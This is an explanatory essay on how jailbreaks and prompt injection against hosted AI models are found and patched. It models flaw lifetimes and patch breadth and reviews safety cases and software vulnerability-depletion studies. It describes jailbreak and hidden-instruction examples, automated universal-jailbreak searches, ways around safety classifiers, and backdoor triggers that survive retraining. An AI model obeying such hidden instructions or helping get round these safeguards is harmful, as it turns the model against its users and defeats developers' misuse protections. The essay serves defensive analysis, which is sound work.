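# The race between finding and patching flaws in centrally deployed AI models

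## How deployed AI models are attacked and repaired

Most companies that sell access to a large AI model deploy it centrally, meaning that they keep it on their own computers or a cloud partner's, and customers send requests to it over the internet. Repairs are easy to deliver because one change on the servers protects every user. However, one flaw also works against every copy of the model, and anyone with an account can look for it. Criminals, hobbyists, academics and red teams (people or programs that attack a system with permission, to find its flaws) search the same model at the same time. One question is whether attackers or defenders tend to be ahead in that search. Another is whether a patch, meaning any change a developer makes in the model or around it to stop a known attack, stops only the reported attack or also some that nobody has found yet.

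### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, and place further checks around the model. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what those safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a museum might run a chatbot for children and instruct it not to reveal the answers to a treasure hunt. A child could jailbreak it by asking for a bedtime story in which a guard walks past every hiding place, so that the story contains the answers. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for the treasure hunt, and universal if the same kind of story can also be used to get the staff rota, the alarm code and whatever else the museum wanted to keep secret.

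Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, defines these as jailbreaks that succeed across many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Universality matters because a serious cyberattack with a model's help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. OpenAI argues that if every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the model's work would get worse and the attacker's effort would grow exponentially.

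The definition of a jailbreak is less settled, so any count of jailbreaks depends on the definition used. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak test on the model alone, without the other safeguards it uses in production, so a prompt that succeeds in that test may still fail against the product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about a model released on 9 June of that year, has a separate category for minor jailbreaks. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so a prompt may get past a block without obtaining anything dangerous. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of sensitive answers from Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance.

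Prompt injection is an attack on a model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's interests. This doesn't require an account with the model's developer. For example, suppose somebody asks an AI assistant to compare three bakeries, and one bakery has put an instruction on its website, in white text on a white background, for AI models to rank it first. The user gets a skewed ranking and has no reason to suspect it.

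### Where a developer can intervene

The quickest fix is to edit the standing instructions that the developer supplies with each conversation, which requires no new training. OpenAI, for instance, uses these instructions to set when a model operating a computer must ask the user before taking a risky step, and it lists being able to update the rules rapidly as one of the benefits. But the edit leaves the model and all its abilities unchanged. The new rule holds only as far as the model follows it, and jailbreaks work by getting models to break their rules.

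Safety classifiers are the next fastest to repair. These separate automated checks block dangerous requests or answers. In OpenAI's two-tier system, a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology or hacking, and a second model examines those and blocks the high-risk answers. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic did so in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Between 12 and 30 June, it reviewed the evidence with the US government and trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only that technique. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did, a problem known as over-blocking.

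A classifier blocks access to a model's ability without removing it, so an attacker who finds a way around the classifier can still use that ability in full. OpenAI measured this during an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on specialised chips). With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker solve 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity problems. The model solved 83.6% without any jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards running, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added further mitigations.

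Retraining changes the model itself. It is slower because the developer has to collect examples, train the model, and retest everything else it does, but the gains can be large. On OpenAI's test of known prompt injections in search results and in calls to outside tools, the robustness score rose from 0.423 out of 1 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the July family. Retraining can also change behavior that the developer wanted to leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refuses far fewer harmless biology questions than its predecessor, but its score for safe handling of the most severe biology requests fell from 0.958 to 0.943.

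Researchers have looked for ways to adjust a deployed model without fully retraining it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small add-on that cut the success rate of three published jailbreak methods to zero on the harmful behaviours tested. Other fixes have proved narrower. *Patcher* (2026) examines backdoors, which are secret triggers that an attacker plants during training. It finds that further training typically fixes only the reported case, and the trigger still works in other contexts. Ordinary jailbreaks have no planted trigger, so this result does not carry over directly, but developers face a similar difficulty because a jailbreak report shows them one prompt and not the weakness that made it work.

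A developer can also act against users instead of fixing flaws. When OpenAI's monitoring flags an account, the company runs a deeper automated review, and in some cases a manual one, and may suspend or ban the user as soon as the review ends. But the jailbreak still works for everyone else, and the banned user may return under another name. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because defending computer systems looks much like attacking them. Bans are even less effective against prompt injection, because the account involved belongs to the victim.

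The developer can also limit a feature by changing settings on its servers. It can switch the feature off or reserve it for users whose identity it has checked, as OpenAI does with its most sensitive hacking and biology functions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. Such limits reduce the number of people who can try an attack, but those who keep access can still exploit the flaw, as can anyone who takes over one of their accounts.

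The last resort is to withdraw the model. Anthropic had to do this with both models on 12 June 2026, after the Amazon report had reached the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records that the company was ordered to bar foreign nationals from the two models. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Withdrawal stops an attack more completely than any other measure, but it also disrupts ordinary users the most. Attackers can still switch to other models. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report.

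### Installed software and open-weight models

The maker of a web browser or an operating system may write a fix in a day, but the fix does not protect a machine until its owner installs it, which can take a long time. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out from a security patch how to exploit the flaw, and they can then attack machines that still run the old version. Central deployment largely closes this gap, because the new version replaces the old one when it goes live and outsiders do not receive a copy of the fix to analyze. Even a centrally deployed model may be offered through several services, though. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services, customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait for it to be switched on there separately.

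A patch for a centrally deployed model is easy to deliver but hard to write. Anthropic considers software vulnerabilities generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code and correct it, but a jailbreak exploits a model's general ability to respond to language, so there is no faulty line to correct.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run. The developer cannot push a fix to copies that people have already downloaded. It may publish an improved version later, but the earlier files keep working on every computer that holds them. Classifiers, account bans and standing instructions all sit on the developer's servers, so whoever runs the model elsewhere decides whether to have anything like them. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the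 developer gives up much of the ability it would have with a hosted service to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

A downloaded model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, but the new owner can train them out. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports on TamperBench, a tool that simulates a range of such attacks. Its creators concluded that current defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model stays safe. The problem gets worse as models age. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, observes that safety improvements are not added to older models, while some of the harm those models could do will be just as serious in ten years. A company can retire an old model from its own servers, but it cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

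One defence does travel with the weights, which is to leave the dangerous knowledge out before release. A jailbreak cannot extract a skill that the model never acquired. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in its own apps on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. It removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments, and kept general coding. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

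| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts took K3.1 Pro from above its rival to below it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing open models' hacking abilities. But they seem to offer little protection. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, probably because much of hacking is general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anyone with suitable data and enough computing power could also try to train the missing material back in.

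Open-weight models limit how long central repair can keep a capability from attackers. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks. Even if a developer keeps its own model well patched for years, after some months an attacker can get a similar ability from an open-weight model that no one can patch centrally.

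### Three meanings of "leading"

Leading the race can mean finding flaws first. Anthropic's stated goal is for the company and its safety partners to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious users discover them. Outsiders can seldom check who was first, because an attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. How much a red team's work hinders attackers also depends on rediscovery, which occurs when a second party independently finds the same flaw. If rediscovery is rare, a red team can find and fix many flaws without fixing the ones attackers know about.

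Leading may also refer to how long a flaw stays useful. This flaw lifetime runs from when an attacker discovers the flaw until it no longer works. It includes the time before the flaw is reported, so a developer that repairs every flaw within a day of hearing about it may still face lifetimes of months. Monitoring is meant to shorten the time before a report, and it is one reason Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5.

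OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and wants finding them to take considerable time and effort. Anthropic likewise aims to make universal jailbreaks take a great deal of effort to produce. The effort varies between attackers, since a method that took a specialist months to develop may take the next person no effort to obtain once it is online. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores the difficulty of obtaining a technique separately from the effort of turning it into a working attack.

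A developer can be ahead in one of these senses and behind in another. Suppose it shuts down every jailbreak within a day of its first use, but a practised attacker needs only an afternoon to find a new one. Flaw lifetimes are then very short, but the attacker still has a working jailbreak on most days. OpenAI reports that testers from the British institute often built universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours. How long the next search takes depends on patch breadth, the share of still unknown attacks that a patch also stops. If the attacker searches more or less at random, a patch that stops half of these attacks doubles the expected search time, while one that stops only the reported attack hardly increases it.

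## A simple model of the race

A short calculation shows how the number of attackers, the speed of repair and the breadth of each patch together affect the race. Its inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements of any real system.

### Arrivals and lifetimes

Suppose N attackers search an AI model for flaws, and each finds an average of r new ones per day. Together they find Nr flaws a day. For example, a hundred attackers who each find one flaw every hundred days together find one a day. The total would be lower if they often found the same flaws, since each flaw counts only once.

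A flaw's lifetime is how long it stays live. In a centrally deployed AI model, this is the detection time, which lasts until the developer learns of the flaw, plus the repair time, which lasts from then until a patch is running. For software that people install themselves, the lifetime also includes the delay before each user updates.

The average number of live flaws is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean lifetime, or N × r × W, where W is the mean lifetime in days. In the same way, if ten customers arrive at a café each hour and stay for half an hour on average, the café holds five customers on average.

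If we also assume that attackers find flaws at random and independently of one another, the chance that no flaw is live at a given moment is e^(−NrW), where e is about 2.718. This chance depends only on the mean lifetime of a flaw, not on how lifetimes vary, so it is the same whether every flaw lasts two days or most last an hour and a few last for weeks, as long as the mean is two days.

The update delay can be far longer than the time a developer takes to detect and repair a flaw. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used earlier studies of ordinary software to estimate that a typical patch takes about 100 days to reach half the machines that need it. On their assumptions, the mean delay is 144 days. They calculated that writing patches instantly would hardly change the share of machines open to attack, while installing them faster would greatly reduce it.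 If attackers find one flaw a day and the developer detects and repairs each in two days, the average machine has 146 live flaws with this update delay, while a centrally deployed AI model has two because it has no update delay.

### A worked example

If one new flaw appears each day and flaws last two days on average, an average of two flaws are live at any time. The AI model has no live flaws e^(−2), or about 14%, of the time, so somebody has a working attack the other 86% of the time.

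Now suppose one flaw in ten stays hidden for 60 days longer. The mean lifetime rises to 2 + 60/10 = 8 days, and 8 flaws are live on average. The AI model is then free of live flaws for about three hours a year.

Suppose instead that no flaw stays hidden, but each patch also removes 10% of the remaining discovery rate. After 20 patches, attackers find flaws at 0.9^20, or 12%, of the original rate. The average number of live flaws falls to 0.24, and the AI model is flaw-free 78% of the time. If the developer writes one patch for each flaw attackers find, the 20 patches take about 65 days, because attackers find flaws more and more slowly.

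| Case | New flaws per day | Mean lifetime (days) | Average live flaws | Time without a live flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| Twice the attackers, half the lifetime | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14% |
| One flaw in ten hidden 60 days longer | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.03% |
| After 20 patches that each remove 10% | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | 78% |
| Hidden flaws and 20 such patches | 0.12 | 8 | 0.97 | 38% |

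### Speed, hidden flaws and breadth

A developer that repairs flaws twice as fast gains nothing if the number of attackers doubles in the same period. For a popular AI model, the number of attackers may grow with the number of users. To offset that growth by speed alone, the developer would have to halve its response time each time the number of attackers doubled, and at some point it can't train and test a patch any faster.

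Hidden flaws can outnumber all other live flaws. In the example, they make up a tenth of discoveries but 6.2 of the 8 live flaws. If the developer cut its normal response time from two days to one, 7 flaws would still be live. It would reduce that number far more by finding hidden flaws sooner, through monitoring, rewards for reports, or its own red team.

Very long lifetimes are common in ordinary software. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, analysed 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. The repair times had a heavy tail, meaning that very long delays were much more common than a simple random process would produce. The flaws' full lifetimes could be longer, because repair times start when an automated testing system reports the flaw and exclude any period when only an attacker knew of it. Whether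 repair times at AI developers have a similar tail depends on how the developers receive and handle reports.

Faster patching shortens the lifetimes of flaws but does not change the rate at which new ones are found. Bans and access limits may reduce the number of attackers. A patch lowers the rate at which the remaining attackers find new flaws only through its breadth.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) used a similar calculation to show how badly a defender does by fixing flaws one at a time. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. A spare-time attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds many, but probably not that one. Anderson calculated that the defender would find 100,000 bugs and have a 10% chance of finding the attacker's. The stated inputs actually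 give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes the defender's position worse. Anderson also considered a single fix for many bugs. If half of them were stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might remove all of those at once.

The 10% in the worked example and the assumption that it stays constant are both guesses. A constant share has some support in ordinary software. *A software reliability model based on a geometric sequence of failure rates* draws on projects at Siemens and elsewhere in which each fault caused failures at a fixed fraction of the rate of the one before. If that fraction is 90%, repairing the most frequent fault always removes 10% of the remaining total.

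However, *Reliability growth models* describes an alternative in which the gain per repair shrinks, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults early. A repair may also introduce new faults. If the first patch removes 10% of the remaining discovery rate, the second 5%, the third 3.3%, and so on, 20 patches leave 1.4 live flaws on average, and the AI model is flaw-free only 25% of the time. How much breadth helps therefore depends heavily on whether later patches stay broad, and on how broad real patches are, which only experiments can show.

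### What the race model leaves out

In the race model, a jailbreak that produces a rude poem counts the same as one that produces a working cyberattack. A developer could therefore reduce the count by fixing many trivial flaws while a dangerous one remained unfixed. Yun and colleagues also give every flaw equal priority and leave differences in severity for later work.

The count doesn't show how many attackers hold each flaw either. Take the hundred attackers who each find a flaw every hundred days, and suppose each flaw lasts two days. If they keep their finds to themselves, any one of them has a working attack about 2% of the time. If they share every find at once, each has one 86% of the time. Sharing greatly increases the danger without changing the number of live flaws.

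Sharing also undermines the assumption that discoveries are independent. A new technique often suggests variants, so discoveries may come in clusters. Suppose that attackers find flaws five at a time, once every five days on average, and that a single patch removes each cluster after two days. The average number of live flaws is still 2, but the AI model is flaw-free 67% of the time instead of 14%. The average is therefore more reliable than the flaw-free share, because this clustering doesn't change it.

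The model also assumes that the developer starts work on every flaw as soon as it learns of it. In practice, flaws may have to wait. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) divides a flaw's lifetime into the time before the defender discovers it, the time it waits for repair and the time it takes to patch. Under the paper's assumptions, if a team can fix 1.25 flaws a day and receives one a day, the average flaw is repaired four days after it is reported. A 20% increase in reports, to 1.2 a day, raises that average to 20 days.

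Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, considers company networks, where AI tools may soon find flaws faster than staff can fix them. The backlog then grows as discovery improves, and Faghani assumes that overloaded staff also get worse at picking out the most dangerous reports. The same could happen to an AI developer that offers large rewards for jailbreaks without enough people to check the reports. But one broad patch may deal with many reports, so the developer's backlog may clear faster than its size suggests.

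#### AI on both sides

AI can be a tool for finding flaws as well as a target. If it lets attackers find flaws and developers remove them four times as fast, the average in the race model stays the same, but attackers may still do more damage. In an example by Yun and colleagues, when new flaws, exploits and patches all speed up fourfold, the number of open flaws doesn't change, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If patching doesn't speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

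Cosandal and colleagues get a bleaker result when they assume that each attacker who uses a flaw draws in others. In their starting case, the number of attackers per flaw grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and clear the patching queue at an effective rate of 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average before it disappears. Doubling the main abilities on both sides raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55 but the discovery rate to only 0.50. The average number of exploits per flaw then has no upper limit, even though patching is six times as fast. This happens because a few flaws stay undiscovered for a long time, and the number of attackers using each of them grows faster than the share of flaws still undiscovered shrinks.

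This result depends on which rates double. The researchers did not change how fast attackers finish with a flaw and move on, or how fast new flaws appear. If those rates had doubled too, everything would have happened twice as fast, and the average would have stayed at 34 exploits per flaw. The explosion also disappears in another version of their model, in which attackers gradually lose interest.

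When a simple model of the race is applied to centrally deployed AI, its most doubtful assumption is probably that a flaw's lifetime doesn't depend on how many people exploit it. A developer that monitors its servers is more likely to notice a jailbreak when thousands of people try it. Popular jailbreaks may therefore be patched sooner than those that a few careful attackers keep to themselves.

Defenders' AI systems may gain an advantage by sharing what they find. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that one system's discovery can quickly reach everybody who uses the affected software. A patch to a hosted AI model reaches every user as soon as it goes live. But the essay also lists unknowns, including how plentiful flaws are, how easy they are to find, and how well attackers will coordinate.

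The rate of discovery also varies between AI models and search methods. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a toolkit that breaks jailbreaks into building blocks and automatically recombines them. In a test with several hundred thousand prompts, it found no universal jailbreak in the two strongest AI models. r seems very low for this method and those two models, but it may be higher for a person with an idea that isn't among the building blocks.

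### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

A developer cares less about the number of live flaws than about the harm that attackers can do with them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate that harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the risk added by the assistant stays below a set threshold. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible approach that developers would have to adapt to their own circumstances.

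The developer begins with a list of harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. Red teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer records how long each person takes to get one answer, two answers, and so on. It measures the effect of account bans separately. During the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account.

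An "uplift model" turns these times into a risk. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the project each year, how long each is willing to keep trying, how likely success is after a given time, and how much damage a success would do. The expected yearly damage is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time that novices invest. The integral averages the chance of success over novices who give up early and novices who persist. Safeguards enter through p(t), because time spent on jailbreaks delays the project.

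For example, suppose a project needs 60 answers and a novice can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If the red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards for all 60 answers takes another 100 days, the novice needs 120 days in total. Suppose 40% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 2% for 120, and that those who get all the answers have the same chance of success either way. The safeguards then reduce the expected damage to a twentieth of what it would be without them. To get the uplift, the developer subtracts the damage that novices would do without any AI assistant.

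The estimate soon becomes outdated because many more people attack the assistant after release. The red team therefore keeps testing, and it may look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve its safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose this one-month deadline arbitrarily, then simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all safeguards useless. In their example, the deadline is short enough because the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, since novices need time to complete their projects even with an unrestricted assistant.

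### Testing a 24-hour patch cycle

The hypothetical developer also retrains the assistant and its safety classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. These come from the classifiers, the internet, and people who report them for a reward.

Ordinary red-teaming understates how useful this routine is. A red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning can work through all 60 requests before the next update, so the result is much the same as if the developer never patched. A novice with the same jailbreak would get a few answers, spend the rest of the day acting on them, and perhaps find the next morning that the jailbreak had stopped working.

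Clymer and colleagues propose to run the patching routine during the test after 24 hours or after a fixed number of answers, whichever comes first. The fixed number is the most answers a real attacker could use in a day, which is three in their example. If each patch stops the jailbreak in use, a red teamer now needs 20 working jailbreaks to get 60 answers. Each patch delays the red teamer by only a few minutes if a small edit restores the jailbreak, but broad patches could add days of work. The corrected test therefore measures how broad the patches are as well as how quickly they are made.

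If red teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer will see too few patches to judge them. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of any jailbreak they find and giving them to different red teamers. The developer can then observe many times what happens after a patch, so chance affects the result less. But these versions all come from one jailbreak, so the results may be weak evidence of how the safeguards cope with an unrelated technique.

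Neither correction deals fully with hidden flaws. Red teamers submit their successful answers for grading, so the developer can see every jailbreak they use, which it can't do with real attackers. If the developer trains on jailbreaks from the test that it would have missed in deployment, their detection time in the test is effectively zero. In deployment, a novice with a jailbreak that stays hidden for 60 days could get 180 answers at three a day, enough for three projects of the size in the example. A fairer test would let the patching routine use only the jailbreaks that the developer's monitoring, web searches and reward scheme would have caught.

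### How well the assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions behind it and say that some are false, but that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them.

The limit on useful answers per day is among the model's weaker assumptions. An attacker who expects a patch tomorrow has reason to ask for everything today and read the answers later. The limit also fits laboratory work, where each step takes time, better than hacking, where an AI agent might use hundreds of answers in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues say the limit should be an upper bound on what an attacker could use, but for hacking that bound may be so high that a daily patch hardly interrupts the attack.

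The uplift model also treats attempts as independent and evenly spread over the year, and the simulation assumes that a new universal jailbreak doesn't attract more of them. A jailbreak that spreads online could attract more attempts, and if it doubled them, the risk would reach the threshold sooner than the simulated three months. The developer could allow for this by simulating a surge of novices after the jailbreak's release.

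The safety case also requires red teamers to be more skilled, on average, than novices. That is easy to achieve, but novices can use jailbreaks that other people found. Ten specialists who are each 20 times as productive as an amateur find only as many flaws as 200 amateurs. The red team can make up for much of this disadvantage by using public and black-market jailbreaks, but it cannot buy those that nobody sells.

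Red teams may also stop too early. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reports tests of Anthropic's safety classifiers, notes that its red teamers were only a subset of potential attackers. They received their reward once they obtained half the detail an unrestricted AI model would give, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

That paper includes its own rough estimate of how far safeguards reduce the risk. It treats a dangerous project as a series of independent, equally difficult steps. If a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working at each of ten steps, it works at all ten less than once in a thousand tries. But a universal jailbreak that works at one step will probably work at the next, so the true chance could be much higher. Clymer and colleagues largely avoid this problem by recording how long the same person takes to get many answers, including any obtained with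 a single universal jailbreak.

Rapid patching depends most on the assumption that a novice needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. Some attacks are much faster. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents first gained control of a real system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. The attacker may have been far more capable than the novices in the safety case, but a 24-hour patch cycle would have been too slow even if the developer had noticed the misuse immediately. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem. A developer facing them has to block requests as they arrive and keep working jailbreaks rare, because a patch would come after the harm was done.

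## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

Fixing fifty flaws makes the next one much harder to find if a product has a hundred, but makes no noticeable difference if it has a million. Patching flaws one at a time therefore wins in the long run if flaws are few. If they are practically endless, patching can shorten how long each flaw lasts, but attackers will always find more. The worked example in the race model assumed that patches shrink the supply. Researchers can check that assumption for ordinary software against many years of records. Language models are too new for that, but several mathematical proofs bear on whether their flaws can ever run out.

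### Depletion in ordinary software

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that the great effort people put into finding and fixing flaws might be doing little good. The argument starts with a researcher who discovers a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. A report leads to a public patch, which also alerts attackers to the flaw, and they can then break into machines whose owners haven't updated. Silence does harm only if an attacker later finds the same flaw. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

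p × (A + B) > B

where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, A is the damage attackers do while the flaw is secret, and B is the damage they do after it becomes public. If A and B are equal, p has to be above 50%. Rescorla expected A to be smaller than B, because few attackers know about a secret flaw, and p then has to be higher still.

The value of p depends on how quickly the supply of flaws runs down. If a program has a nearly endless number of flaws and people find them in random order, an attacker is very unlikely to find the same one as the researcher. Rescorla therefore used a US government database of flaws to look for signs that discoveries slow down as a program ages. Four programs, including Windows NT 4.0, showed no significant decline in the rate of discovery. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the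 1999 group showed a clear decline.

When Rescorla pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, discoveries fell with age. This exaggerates the decline, because no old flaws could yet have been found in programs released near the end of the period, but even the exaggerated decline was slow. Rescorla puts the half-life, the time it takes to find half the flaws, at about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, while the fitted curve implies 2.8. At that pace, attackers would probably not find a given flaw for years, and Rescorla counted the delay as a benefit of not reporting it. If people value harm next year 3% less than harm today, reporting is worthwhile only if a flaw does at least 12% more damage when attackers find it first than when researchers do.

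The case against reporting is much weaker for a centrally deployed AI model. The developer can patch every user's copy at once without announcing the flaw, so B is close to zero and the inequality holds whenever rediscovery is possible. Rescorla similarly noted that searching for software flaws might be worthwhile if companies could fix them without disclosing them. However, if p is tiny, each fix prevents very little harm, so a developer still needs to know whether the supply of flaws runs down.

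In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied to Rescorla with better data on one free operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long prioritized security. Its public archive contains every change to the code, so they could work out when each flaw was introduced. Rescorla's database did not reliably record this.

Ozment and Schechter collected 140 flaws found between May 1998 and November 2005. About 62% were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They also tried seven statistical models of how discoveries slow down, and one predicted the data acceptably. According to that model, people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the period, which would leave about 40.

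The supply of flaws was shrinking slowly. Half of the original flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found, and the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Ozment had predicted faster depletion in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), but the larger data set showed that it was slower.

Flaws may also run out more slowly than the decline suggests. Nobody recorded how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so reports might have fallen partly because fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes as a single flaw, which they acknowledge may make depletion look faster. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, since they chose it for its developers' attention to security.

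New code adds to the supply of flaws. Later changes introduced the other 38% of the OpenBSD flaws. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 263 OpenBSD flaws from 1998 to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. The number of flaws per line of code fell in both products as they aged. But in newly written code it rose and fell with no clear trend, so developers were not reliably writing safer code. The most recent versions may also look safer than they are, because people are still finding their flaws.

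Ozment and Schechter therefore seem to be right that the supply of flaws shrinks, at least in carefully maintained software, and Rescorla seems to be right that it shrinks slowly. A company that patches an old program for a decade can expect attackers to have a harder time, but it shouldn't expect that after one year.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery, when separate searches find the same flaw, also indicates how large the supply is. Suppose two teams search a program separately and each finds 100 flaws. If the program has 1,000 equally findable flaws, the teams would have about 10 in common by chance. If it has 100,000, they would usually have none in common.

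Two research groups published estimates of rediscovery in 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The exploits came from a private collection built between 2002 and 2016, and the flaws they used had no public patch when the exploits were added. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to software makers and counted how often two different parties had reported the same one. Their overall rate was 12.7%. The table includes two other RAND figures that CyberScoop reported.

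| Flaws | Share found by someone else |
|---|---|
| RAND's private collection, after 90 days | 0.87% |
| RAND's private collection, after one year | 5.7% |
| RAND's private collection, after 14 years | 40% |
| Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND's rate depends on how long one waits, so it has no single value to compare with 12.7%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that RAND measured only how often a secret flaw became public. RAND could not count any case in which a foreign intelligence agency found one of the same flaws and kept it secret too, so the true rate of rediscovery in its collection could be higher.

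Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* also reports that private flaw hunters use a variety of tools and look for different kinds of flaws from those who publish their finds. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often search the same popular product for the same reward. Herr and colleagues also counted Google's automated testing system as one of the parties. The first version of their paper included some duplicates that this system generated alone and some repeat reports from the same person. Removing these was one reason the Chrome and Firefox rates fell by about three percentage points.

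Neither estimate directly gives the number of remaining flaws. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, and two teams that both find the easy ones will have many in common even if thousands of hard ones remain. Two teams with very different methods may have few in common even if the supply is small. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a set of slides that both groups presented together, notes that a low rate of overlap can mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are hard to find.

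The rates suggest how much a red team's work disrupts attackers. If a red team finds and fixes 100 flaws, then at RAND's one-year rate outsiders would have found and published about 6 of them within a year. At the Android rate, someone else would have reported about 22. At either rate, most of the fixes are for flaws that nobody else was about to find. A red team that wants to hinder attackers should therefore search where attackers search, with similar tools, or write patches broad enough to also fix flaws it hasn't found.

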